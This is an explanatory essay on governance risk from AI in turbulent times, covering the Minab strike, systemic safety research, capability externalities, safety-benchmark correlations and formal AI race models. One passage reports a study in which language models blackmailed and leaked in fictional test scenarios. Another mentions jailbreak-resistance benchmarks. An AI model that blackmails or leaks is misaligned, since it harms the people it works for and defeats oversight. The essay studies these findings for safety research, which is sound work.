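# Technical Research to Reduce Governance Risk from AI in an Unstable World

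## What governance risk and global turbulence mean

*Governance risk* is the risk that institutions will cause harm by developing, deploying or directing AI badly, even if the system works as designed. Most AI safety research deals instead with harm from faulty systems. *Global turbulence* is instability within or between states, such as a crisis, a war or a sudden upheaval. It increases governance risk by making hasty or mistaken decisions more likely. Some AI safety researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, think technical research can reduce these risks, alongside law and diplomacy.

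### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. Maven, which had Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, said AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

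Accounts of what went wrong point mostly to human error and outdated records. US officers drew up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, The New York Times reported. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) notes that the school building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military's systems were not connected and the analyst's note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. People familiar with the operation told Semafor that human error, not an algorithm, was to blame, as Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports. Bloomberg's later investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed staffing cuts and overreliance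 on AI alongside the flawed intelligence and old satellite images, according to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, which left AI's role unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If the reports are accurate, though, the software worked roughly as designed. It quickly suggested sites from old records, and a military in a hurry then acted on the result without enough checking. It is hard to say whether the same records would have led to the same strike without AI.

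Lavender, an AI system the Israeli military used in Gaza to list thousands of suspected targets, fits the definition of governance risk more closely. TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties* recounts +972 Magazine's findings that the system had a known error rate of around 10% and that the person checking its output spent an average of 20 seconds on each review. Errors at a rate the users already know about are not malfunctions, and the institution was responsible for the decision to give each case 20 seconds.

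### How the two terms arose

Neither governance risk nor global turbulence has an official definition. The definition of governance risk used here follows a point in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) that even reliable machine learning (ML) systems will not ensure safety if the institutions that steer them decide poorly. The paper gives the example of the Cold War, when misunderstanding and "political turbulence" led to several close calls even though nuclear weapons were a dependable technology.

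They do not define turbulence, and neither do Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), who wrote in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that large automated cyberattacks could lead to political turbulence and wars between great powers, and that cooperation makes the world less turbulent. The definition above is therefore a working one, inferred from how these researchers use the word. In their examples, leaders face high stakes with little time and poor information. Because the definition identifies turbulence partly by its effect on decisions, it cannot be used as evidence that turbulence has that effect.

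### Hazards inside a system and around it

Hendrycks and Mazeika took much of their vocabulary from the engineering of dangerous industrial plants and machines. An *inherent hazard* is a characteristic danger of the system itself, such as the toxic materials in a chemical works or an image classifier that mistakes a school for a barracks. A *systemic hazard* comes from the people and technology around the system, including its management and safety culture. An example would be a classifier that correctly reads the data it is given, but gets that data from a database nobody updates.

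They also break risk down with a schematic equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs show only that the factors interact and are not meant for calculation. A chemical company can lower the risk of a leak by using milder chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika assign one kind of research to each factor. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, reduces the hazard in the model. Monitoring reduces exposure because it lets operators spot problems early, and robustness reduces vulnerability to attacks and highly unusual events. *Systemic safety*, their name for research on a system's surroundings, can address all three factors at once.

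On this view, searching for a single root cause looks misguided. Older methods of accident analysis trace a failure back through a chain of events to its trigger. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer to ask how various factors contributed, including indirect ones such as pressure to produce, the cost of safety features and the judgement of leaders. Opinio Juris makes a similar criticism of the public debate over Minab, which was mostly about whether an AI had mistaken a school for a military site. Focusing on that question means treating the software as a separate source of error and ignoring the targeting operation around it.

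### Accident, misuse and structure

Before 2019, discussions of AI risk usually sorted harms into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added *structural risk*, which arises from the incentives and environment that a technology creates rather than from a single accident or misuse.

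Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and fully or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how the mechanism could work but doesn't prove that it did.

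In this account, AI and structure affect each other. If AI helped a state track an enemy's missiles and submarines, the enemy might fear losing its power to retaliate and so escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. Structure can also change how people handle AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

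Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test for structural risk. If a change in one person's behaviour would have removed most of the danger, the accident or misuse view may be enough. A structural risk would have stayed about the same, because someone else under the same pressure would probably have done the same thing. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep can be more useful than asking what set it off.

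The boundaries between accident, misuse and structural risk are not sharp. In the comments under the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader suggested that negligent but unintended disasters fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, thought that "accident" leaves plenty of room for blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought the word "structural" was the one that suggests nobody in particular was at fault.

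Governance risk overlaps with structural risk but is not the same thing. An institution can run AI badly through carelessness, even when it has no rival. At Minab, linked databases and more staff might well have saved the school, and the US military could have had both without anyone else's consent. The demand for speed is harder to remove, because one side's restraint does little to reduce pressure from its rivals. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

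### Three levels of risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika also sort risks by where they arise, a scheme they credit to a 2001 US defence review and to *Unsolved Problems*.

- **The AI system.** Can an individual system operate safely? Attackers, unusual inputs and abilities that appear unexpectedly all threaten it here.
- **The organisation operating it.** Can the organisation run the system safely once it is in use? Staff may stop heeding alarms that sound too often, thieves may copy the model, or managers may neglect safety to keep up with competitors.
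- **Institutions and society.** Can the bodies that decisively affect AI act in an informed and prudent way? An arms race in AI is the standard example, along with incentives to build AI weapons.

Governance risk lies in organisations and in the institutions above them. Global turbulence affects those institutions first, then the organisations below. For example, a war gives an officer less time to check a target, and an arms race gives a company less time to test a model. Better engineering of the model does not reduce either pressure.

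### Where systemic safety came from

Hendrycks wrote *Unsolved Problems* with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt and released it in September 2021. It set out four problems for machine learning (ML) researchers: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "External Safety". External Safety meant using ML to address risks to how ML systems are handled. A later version renamed it "Systemic Safety", and that name has remained in use.

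Hendrycks made the link to governance explicit in notes for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. Hendrycks wrote that readers could think of the section as technical research for reducing "Governance" risks, and that for those worried mostly about global turbulence, "there still is technical research that can be done". Hendrycks was also more open about the paper's purpose in the notes than in the paper itself. Hendrycks and the other authors wanted to win over ordinary ML researchers, so they kept the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse implicit in the paper and avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

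The section itself is short, and proposes three lines of work:

- **Cyber defence.** ML could detect intruders, find flaws in code and eventually repair them. Weak computer security lets outsiders take control of an otherwise safe AI system, or steal a powerful one and spread it. The authors asked researchers to keep to techniques that are clearly defensive.
- **Forecasting.** ML could estimate the probability of political, economic or epidemic events over the coming months or years. Researchers could test such a system on pivotal events of the past, giving it only data from before each event.
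- **Raising crucial considerations.** Where a forecast answers a well-defined question, an advisory system would suggest which questions to ask. It might point a leader to similar past situations, to options nobody had mentioned or to people whom a decision would affect.

The forecasting and advisory tools are meant to help political leaders and military command centres in a crisis, when they might otherwise rely on what Hendrycks called "unreliable gut reactions". The paper describes this part of the programme as speculative, and says that policy work will be integral to safe deployment and that purely technical fixes have limits.

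Two further ideas appear only as possibilities: tools to help regulators audit the ML industry "could become part of systemic safety", and ML that helps people cooperate might emerge as a research area. Work on auditing tools has mostly taken place in a different field. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika counted ML for cooperation as a third branch of systemic safety, alongside cyber defence and better judgement among leaders, and rated it the most important of the three and the least tractable. AI Safety Book's *Systemic Safety*, a section of a later textbook, extends the term to AI that counters engineered pandemics and disinformation.

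### Three activities that are easy to confuse

That field is *technical AI governance*. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. For example, a method for verifying where an AI chip is located doesn't change any model, but it could let an inspector check whether a country is keeping a promise.

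Alignment research changes the AI system. Systemic safety applies machine learning to the system's surroundings, for instance to a vulnerable network or a leader's understanding of a crisis. Technical AI governance equips people who make or enforce rules for AI. Reuel and colleagues define it fairly narrowly, leaving out government use of AI, the use of AI to defend against harms from AI, and work that directly improves a system's safety, unless that work supports governance. Most of what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021 therefore falls outside that definition, even though Hendrycks presented it as research on governance risks.

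Some projects are hard to classify because the same code can serve either alignment research or technical AI governance, depending on how it is used. An interpretability tool, for example, lets people examine the inner workings of a model. A developer who uses it to find and remove a tendency to deceive is doing alignment research. If an inspector uses it to check a company's claims about its model, it serves technical AI governance, where Reuel and colleagues list the verification of model properties as an open problem.

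Protecting a model from theft belongs to both technical AI governance and systemic safety. Reuel and colleagues include it under security, while Hendrycks and Mazeika give the need to guard powerful models as a main reason for research on cyber defence. An ML program that spots intruders on a company's network is systemic safety, while tamper-proof hardware that does the same job without machine learning fits better under technical AI governance.

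Some models are built to resist modification, so that a user who obtains one cannot easily retrain it for harmful ends. This work resembles alignment or robustness research because engineers change the model itself, but Reuel and colleagues count it as technical AI governance because it would give policymakers another option for preventing misuse. They classify the work by its purpose, so a researcher with a different purpose could fairly classify it elsewhere.

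Developing an AI to advise a head of government without telling comforting falsehoods requires two kinds of research. Hendrycks and Mazeika place honesty in AI under alignment, and tools that improve leaders' judgement under systemic safety. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, because a perfectly honest adviser can still mislead a leader if the intelligence it receives is out of date.

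## The argument for technical work, premise by premise

Hendrycks and colleagues never set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Institutions decide how people use powerful AI.
2. Institutions make worse decisions in turbulent times.
3. Some causes of turbulence are technical or informational, such as insecure networks, misperception and promises that nobody can check.
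4. Research can change those causes for the better.
5. The side effects of the research do not cancel the gain.

If all five premises are true, some technical research lowers governance risk. This conclusion is modest, since even a small reduction would make it true. In a later forum post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author rated cyber defence and better judgement among leaders each two out of three for importance. They added that better judgement would not by itself solve any fundamental problem in AI safety.

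### Premises 1 and 2: evidence from the Cold War

The main evidence for the first two premises is the nuclear close calls of the Cold War. In the forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that humanity has come closest to global catastrophe when leaders had to decide quickly, with inflamed passions and little foresight, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. American planners considered invading the island without knowing that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's officers were out of contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had begun. In both cases the danger was that people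 with working weapons would act on false beliefs about what was happening.

The Cuban Missile Crisis supports premise 1 well. War was far more likely in October 1962 than in September because of what the American and Soviet governments were doing with their bombs and missiles, which worked the same way in both months.

The Cuban Missile Crisis gives more mixed support to premise 2. Turbulence can worsen leaders' judgement, or it can leave their judgement intact but make each decision matter more. The crisis clearly shows the second effect. It is weaker evidence of the first, because Kennedy had nearly a week to deliberate before announcing a response, and he and Khrushchev eventually reached a settlement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's view that an AI built to assume rational opponents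 might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. If Payne is right, human judgement under pressure helped keep the peace.

Which effect matters depends on the kind of research. Work that prevents crises is useful if catastrophe is more likely during a crisis for any reason, but a tool that advises leaders during a crisis helps only if they would otherwise decide badly.

Other close calls did involve faulty technology. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens. In September 1983, a few weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Officers recognised both alarms as false. The warning systems had failed, though the weapons had not, so more reliable technology would have helped. Turbulence probably made the 1983 error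 more dangerous, because officers who expect an attack have more reason to believe an alarm.

None of these cases led to nuclear war, and people remember them because they were frightening. They show how turbulence could raise the risk, but not by how much. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), likewise treats races and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. This classification doesn't measure the amplification either.

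Premise 1 also has an exception for AI that it doesn't have for nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether, after which no institution would decide how to use it. Institutions would still have made the earlier decision to race.

### Premises 3 and 4: causes that research can reach

Computer science cannot address some causes of turbulence. For example, scholars since Thucydides have blamed wars on the uneven growth of rival powers, and a secure network does not change how fast those powers grow.

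But many of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in an AI race come from poor information. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Rivals may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win. A hidden cyberattack could leave a government confident in systems that an enemy has compromised. Fear of a surprise attack, even if unfounded, could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Better measurement, better security and ways of checking a rival's promises could each reduce one of these dangers.

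The "hotline" between Washington and Moscow is a simple precedent. The two governments set up this direct communications link in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage. It used existing technology to address an informational cause of danger. It also depended on both governments being willing to install it and believe the messages they received, which engineers could not ensure.

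Premise 4 is harder to establish for AI, because the same technology can strengthen or weaken these causes. Rendall and colleagues suggest that very advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions that distort human decisions. But they also expect automation to leave less time for decisions. Leaders might rely too heavily on AI advice, adversaries might manipulate it, and a flood of AI-generated data could make miscalculation more likely in a crisis. Supporters of a tool therefore need to show that leaders under pressure would understand the situation better with it than without it.

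### Three routes from research to lower risk

The five premises cover only research that lowers governance risk by stabilising the environment in which institutions act. Cyber defence, forecasting and tools for cooperation mostly work this way. Research can also lower governance risk by making safety cheaper or by showing governments that a proposed rule is feasible. These two approaches would still have some value in a stable world, so they depend much less on premises 2 and 3.

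**Making safety cheaper.** Competitors often drop safety measures that take time or money. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the 737 MAX, which they say Boeing built with unsafe design choices to keep pace with rivals. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. If a safe design had taken less time or money, the pressure to take shortcuts would have been weaker.

Starting safety work early can reduce its cost. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet began as an academic tool with little thought for security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. A larger research community could develop safety methods before designs become fixed. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety,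 partly because a larger community could lower the cost of safety methods and make companies more willing to adopt them.

**Showing that a rule is feasible.** The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives the fullest account of this route in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Critch uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society, such as the demand that AI technology be fair. Computer scientists can *anticipate* demands that will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and begin publishing methods for meeting them. Published methods help to *legitimise* a demand, because laws and professional standards usually have to look achievable before anyone will adopt them. Companies can then *fulfil* the demand, and their success is evidence against competitors who call it impossible.

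Critch argues that when the necessary methods are ten years away, large companies can easily claim that nobody could comply with a rule, and that this claim is harder to defend once the methods exist. Critch also warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because the route depends on people believing what researchers say about them.

Critch scored fields of research out of ten for their help in preventing harm on the scale of human extinction, and called the scores "entirely subjective". Interpretability and accountability got 8. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions got 1, partly because companies need robust products and so already have good reason to fund the research.

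A crisis can help this third route. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". They suggest that, by the time a crisis comes, methods for detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems might be simple and reliable enough to include in regulation. Turbulence can lead to rash rules, but it can also lead to better ones if researchers have done the work beforehand.

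### The debate over Critch's account

Critch doubted that research on reliability makes released products much more reliable. On this view, companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better methods mostly bring the release date forward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Critch's post, offered a different model, in which a company releases a system once its reliability and speed add up to a certain total. An advance in reliability would then lead the company to release a somewhat slower and more reliable system.

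Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions about release, so treating it as the only factor is roughly right. Neither of them offered data. Whether Critch is right matters a lot for the second route, because if safety becomes easier to achieve, developers could release systems earlier. This resembles risk compensation, in which people take bigger risks because a technology has become safer.

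Daniel Filan, another commenter, was more worried about the demands themselves. Some rules are unjust or do little for safety, and established companies can "capture" a regulator so that its rules are lenient towards them and strict towards newcomers. Research that makes rules feasible can help bad rules as well as good ones. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law, and in reply he defended it as the start of a process in which governments decide what companies may design their systems to do. Filan thought the details of such laws mattered more than their role in starting that process. Researchers following Critch's advice would have to judge which demands deserve their help, and a computer science degree does little to prepare them for that.

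Christiano also asked why existing firms and governments could not manage the remaining problems once they had AI systems that did what their users wanted. Critch answered that giving everyone more power to pursue their own aims does not make society healthier, and might speed it towards a destructive outcome. Critch thought an existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than misaligned systems, and accepted "structural risk" as a name for them. Much of the disagreement over priorities depends on this estimate, because people who expect most of the harm to come from AI that nobody can direct will put alignment first.

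### Published objections to calming the environment

Hendrycks and the co-author listed criticisms of their own proposals in the forum post, noting that they did not necessarily agree with these criticisms. They included no direct replies, but their reasons for doing the research answer some of the criticisms.

One criticism is that if nuclear weapons pose little risk of human extinction, a third world war probably poses little risk of it either, so better computer security in general would do little for humanity's survival. The closest reply in the post is that great-power conflict leads states to "search the darkest corners of technology" for devastating weapons, which could include AI that seeks power. The atomic bomb, which came out of a wartime search of this kind, is a strong precedent. The criticism also matters only to people whose sole concern is extinction or permanent collapse,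 since a war that killed a hundred million people would be worth preventing even if the survivors recovered.

Another criticism is that securing AI for one side is "just realpolitik". Keeping a model from the wrong people helps only if it would be much safer with the right ones, and a dangerous model may be about equally dangerous whoever runs it. The case for security made by Hendrycks and his co-author partly avoids this problem, because it also covers intruders who take over a safe system. They also want to keep powerful models from extreme or reckless people, but concede that such people might develop their own. The criticism still applies to a model that its own developers cannot control, since preventing theft does not give them control. But governance risk, as defined here, depends on which institution holds a working system and how carefully that institution makes decisions.

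Indirect effects are also hard to trace. Nobody can point to a war that a better intrusion detector prevented. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents have many contributing factors and no single root cause, so it is a mistake to demand that every safety project show a direct link to a particular failure. That would capture only the simplest causal chains. To make claims of indirect benefit easier to examine, they propose a worksheet in which researchers explain how a project bears on these factors.

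This reply shows that indirect benefits can be real, but not that any particular project has them. It applies equally to harms. Someone who accepts that a forecasting tool might prevent a war through several indirect steps should accept that it might help cause one the same way. Researchers can get better evidence by testing the earlier steps, such as whether officials who use the tool misread a rival less often.

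### Premise 5: capability externalities

A *capability externality* is a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it by comparing two improvements to the same model. One raises only the model's score on a safety measure, while the other also raises its general capability. The second has a less certain effect on overall safety, because a more capable model might avoid more mistakes but could also do more damage if misused.

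Their examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a language model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Developers have used it for summarising, answering questions and writing code. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making the model more intelligent, though supporters often describe it as teaching the model human values. Truthfulness has a similar problem, because it combines honesty with accuracy, and improving accuracy is ordinary capability research.

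Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems do not require them, and that safety researchers can rely on the rest of the field to advance capabilities. But if the rest of the field will soon make an advance anyway, a safety researcher who makes it first does less harm, which weakens Hendrycks and Mazeika's own worry about safety researchers advancing capabilities.

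Hendrycks and a co-author expected work on cyber defence and forecasting to have small externalities, because much of it is engineering that applies existing models, though they were less confident about forecasting. Critics point out that prediction may be the essence of intelligence, in which case a better forecaster might just be a more capable system. The post recommends discouraging forecasting work if it seems to be having this effect. Some research on cooperation could likewise just make AI agents better at games. Cyber defence carries a separate danger, since attackers may also be able to use tools that find flaws for defenders.

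### Do safety scores simply track capability?

Hendrycks later helped to test how far safety scores improve as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the results of dozens of language models on 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests) in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced each model's results to one capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 models trained for chat. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability, using a correlation that runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

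| What the benchmark tests (higher is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting human-written prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

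Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could raise its scores on these simply by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also found it hard to predict from argument alone which benchmarks would track capability, so they recommend measuring and reporting the correlation for every new safety benchmark.

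The result can depend on the choice of measure. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Another measure, which leaves accuracy out of the calculation, had a correlation of only 0.20.

These figures do not directly test premise 5, because they compare different models at one time and cannot show whether a particular safety project made any model more capable. A high correlation suggests that the safety property will probably improve without special effort, so research on it adds less. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything useful.

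Later studies have mostly found a weak or uneven relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little relationship between a model's general ability and its tendency to behave unsafely. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long computer tasks and found that more capable models were generally safer, especially proprietary ones, though capability alone did not make them robustly safe. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, described progress in capability and safety as only partially correlated. It reported that training aimed at safety had reduced vulnerability by much more than general gains in capability would predict.

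*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge did better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards (0.08). With roughly twice as many models, the two safety correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, but the uncertainty was too wide to tell whether either had really changed. Models with similar knowledge scores but different developers still differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices may matter, though the study cannot establish the cause.

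More recent models show a similar split between capability and avoiding harm. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply abstract human rights to people's lives, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the score for avoiding harm by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the capability score by 0.61 and the score for avoiding harm by only 0.11.

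Taken together, the studies suggest that greater capability is unlikely to solve most safety problems by itself, which leaves useful work for safety researchers. They provide much less evidence about systemic safety, because the benchmarks all test models' knowledge or behaviour. None measures whether building a forecasting tool for a government, or an intrusion detector for a power grid, speeds up AI in general.

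### How a small side effect can cancel the gain

An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that over some period there is a 30% chance of an international crisis. A catastrophe involving AI follows in 10% of crises and in 2% of calm periods. The total risk is:

(0.30 × 0.10) + (0.70 × 0.02) = 0.044, or 4.4%

Now suppose that research on cyber defence and misperception cuts the chance of a crisis by a tenth, from 30% to 27%:

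(0.27 × 0.10) + (0.73 × 0.02) = 0.0416, or 4.16%

The total risk has fallen by only about a twentieth, because calm periods still carry some risk. The reduction depends on the gap between 10% and 2%, which comes from premise 2. If catastrophe were just as likely in calm periods as in crises, preventing crises would not lower this risk.

Suppose the same research also makes AI slightly more capable, and this raises both conditional risks by a twentieth, to 10.5% and 2.1%:

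(0.27 × 0.105) + (0.73 × 0.021) = 0.0437, or about 4.37%

Almost all of the gain has gone, and a side effect of 6% would leave the world worse off than before. The research helps only in the 3% of cases where it turns a crisis into a calm period, while its side effect raises the risk in every case. If cheaper safety measures instead cut both conditional risks by a tenth and left the chance of a crisis at 30%, the total risk would fall to 3.96%, a reduction nearly twice the original gain.

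## Whether safer AI slows a race or speeds it up

Safety measures that take less time or money lower risk only if competitors put some of what they save into making their systems safer. A developer that learns to make its system safe in half the time could release the same system with better precautions. It could also use the saved time to make the system more powerful, which would be a case of risk compensation.

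Some people hope that racing will harm safety less if safety work slows companies down less. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains why racing harms safety when several companies are working on similar systems. A company that moves money from safety to speed improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. This can happen even if safety work adds some speed, as long as it adds less than other spending would. If safety work slowed companies down less, they would gain less by cutting it.

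### The first race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this idea mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

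Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability *s*. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

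(s × e) / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity between them removes the risk. With five teams and the original enmity, the risk is 80%.

The model has no term for the cost of safety, but it is easy to add one. Let each unit of safety cost *a* units of score instead of 1. Cutting safety by ε then raises the chance of winning by only *a* × ε/μ, and the same reasoning gives:

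s = μ / (a × e × n)

In this model, halving the cost of safety doubles the amount each team chooses, up to complete safety. So the hopeful argument is right in this model, and there is no risk compensation.

That result depends on which teams the research helps. Here it speeds up careful teams but does nothing for a team that takes no precautions. Much real safety research instead makes an already powerful system less dangerous.

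### How a safety insight can raise the risk

Research of that kind is the subject of a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Their model works like this:

1. Two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage.
2. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology. In every period it has some chance of moving up a level, so a state that is behind can catch up.
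3. In every period a state chooses whether to wait or to use the technology. If it uses it, it can pick the most capable version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is likelier to win and likelier to cause a disaster.
4. The period ends in a victory, in a disaster that harms both states, or in neither, in which case the race goes on. A state at the top level of knowledge has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.
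5. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is again enmity. After a disaster both get −1. Since *e* is less than 1, even bitter enemies would rather lose than share a catastrophe.

A safety insight in this model makes the most capable version less likely to cause a disaster. If the states were going to use that version anyway, total risk falls. But a state that had been waiting, or using the weaker version, may now decide that the capable one is safe enough. That decision also pressures its rival to take more risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, safety improvements "will be attenuated or reversed by risk compensation".

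A safety insight is less likely to increase the risk of disaster when enmity is high. States that dread losing already use the most capable version of AI, so making it safer cannot tempt them to use a more capable one. Friendlier rivals start out more cautious and so can give up more caution in response, which means an insight has to be larger before it lowers the risk. Enmity is still harmful overall, because raising it never lowers the risk of disaster in the model and often increases it.

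A state's position in the race matters too. A state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, but one that still has a decent chance of winning may gamble on AI it barely understands, especially if enmity is high. In that second case, the shared risk falls if the state catches up, because it can then compete with AI it understands better.

### An invented example

A single state's choice between two versions of a technology illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the careful version gives the state a 40% chance of winning and a 2% chance of causing a disaster, while the capable version gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 15% chance of causing a disaster. The state values winning at 1 and a disaster at −2. The careful version is then worth (0.40 × 1) − (0.02 × 2) = 0.36 and the capable version is worth (0.60 × 1) − (0.15 × 2) = 0.30, so the state chooses the careful one.

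Researchers now cut the capable version's risk from 15% to 10%. What happens depends on how much the state wants to win:

| Value of winning | Risk of capable version | Worth of careful version | Worth of capable version | State chooses | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.36 | 0.30 | Careful | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.36 | 0.40 | Capable | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.76 | 0.90 | Capable | 15% |
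| 2 | 10% | 0.76 | 1.00 | Capable | 10% |

When winning is worth 1, the research leads the state to switch to the capable version, and the actual risk rises from 2% to 10%. When winning is worth 2, the state was already using the capable version, so the research lowers the risk from 15% to 10%.

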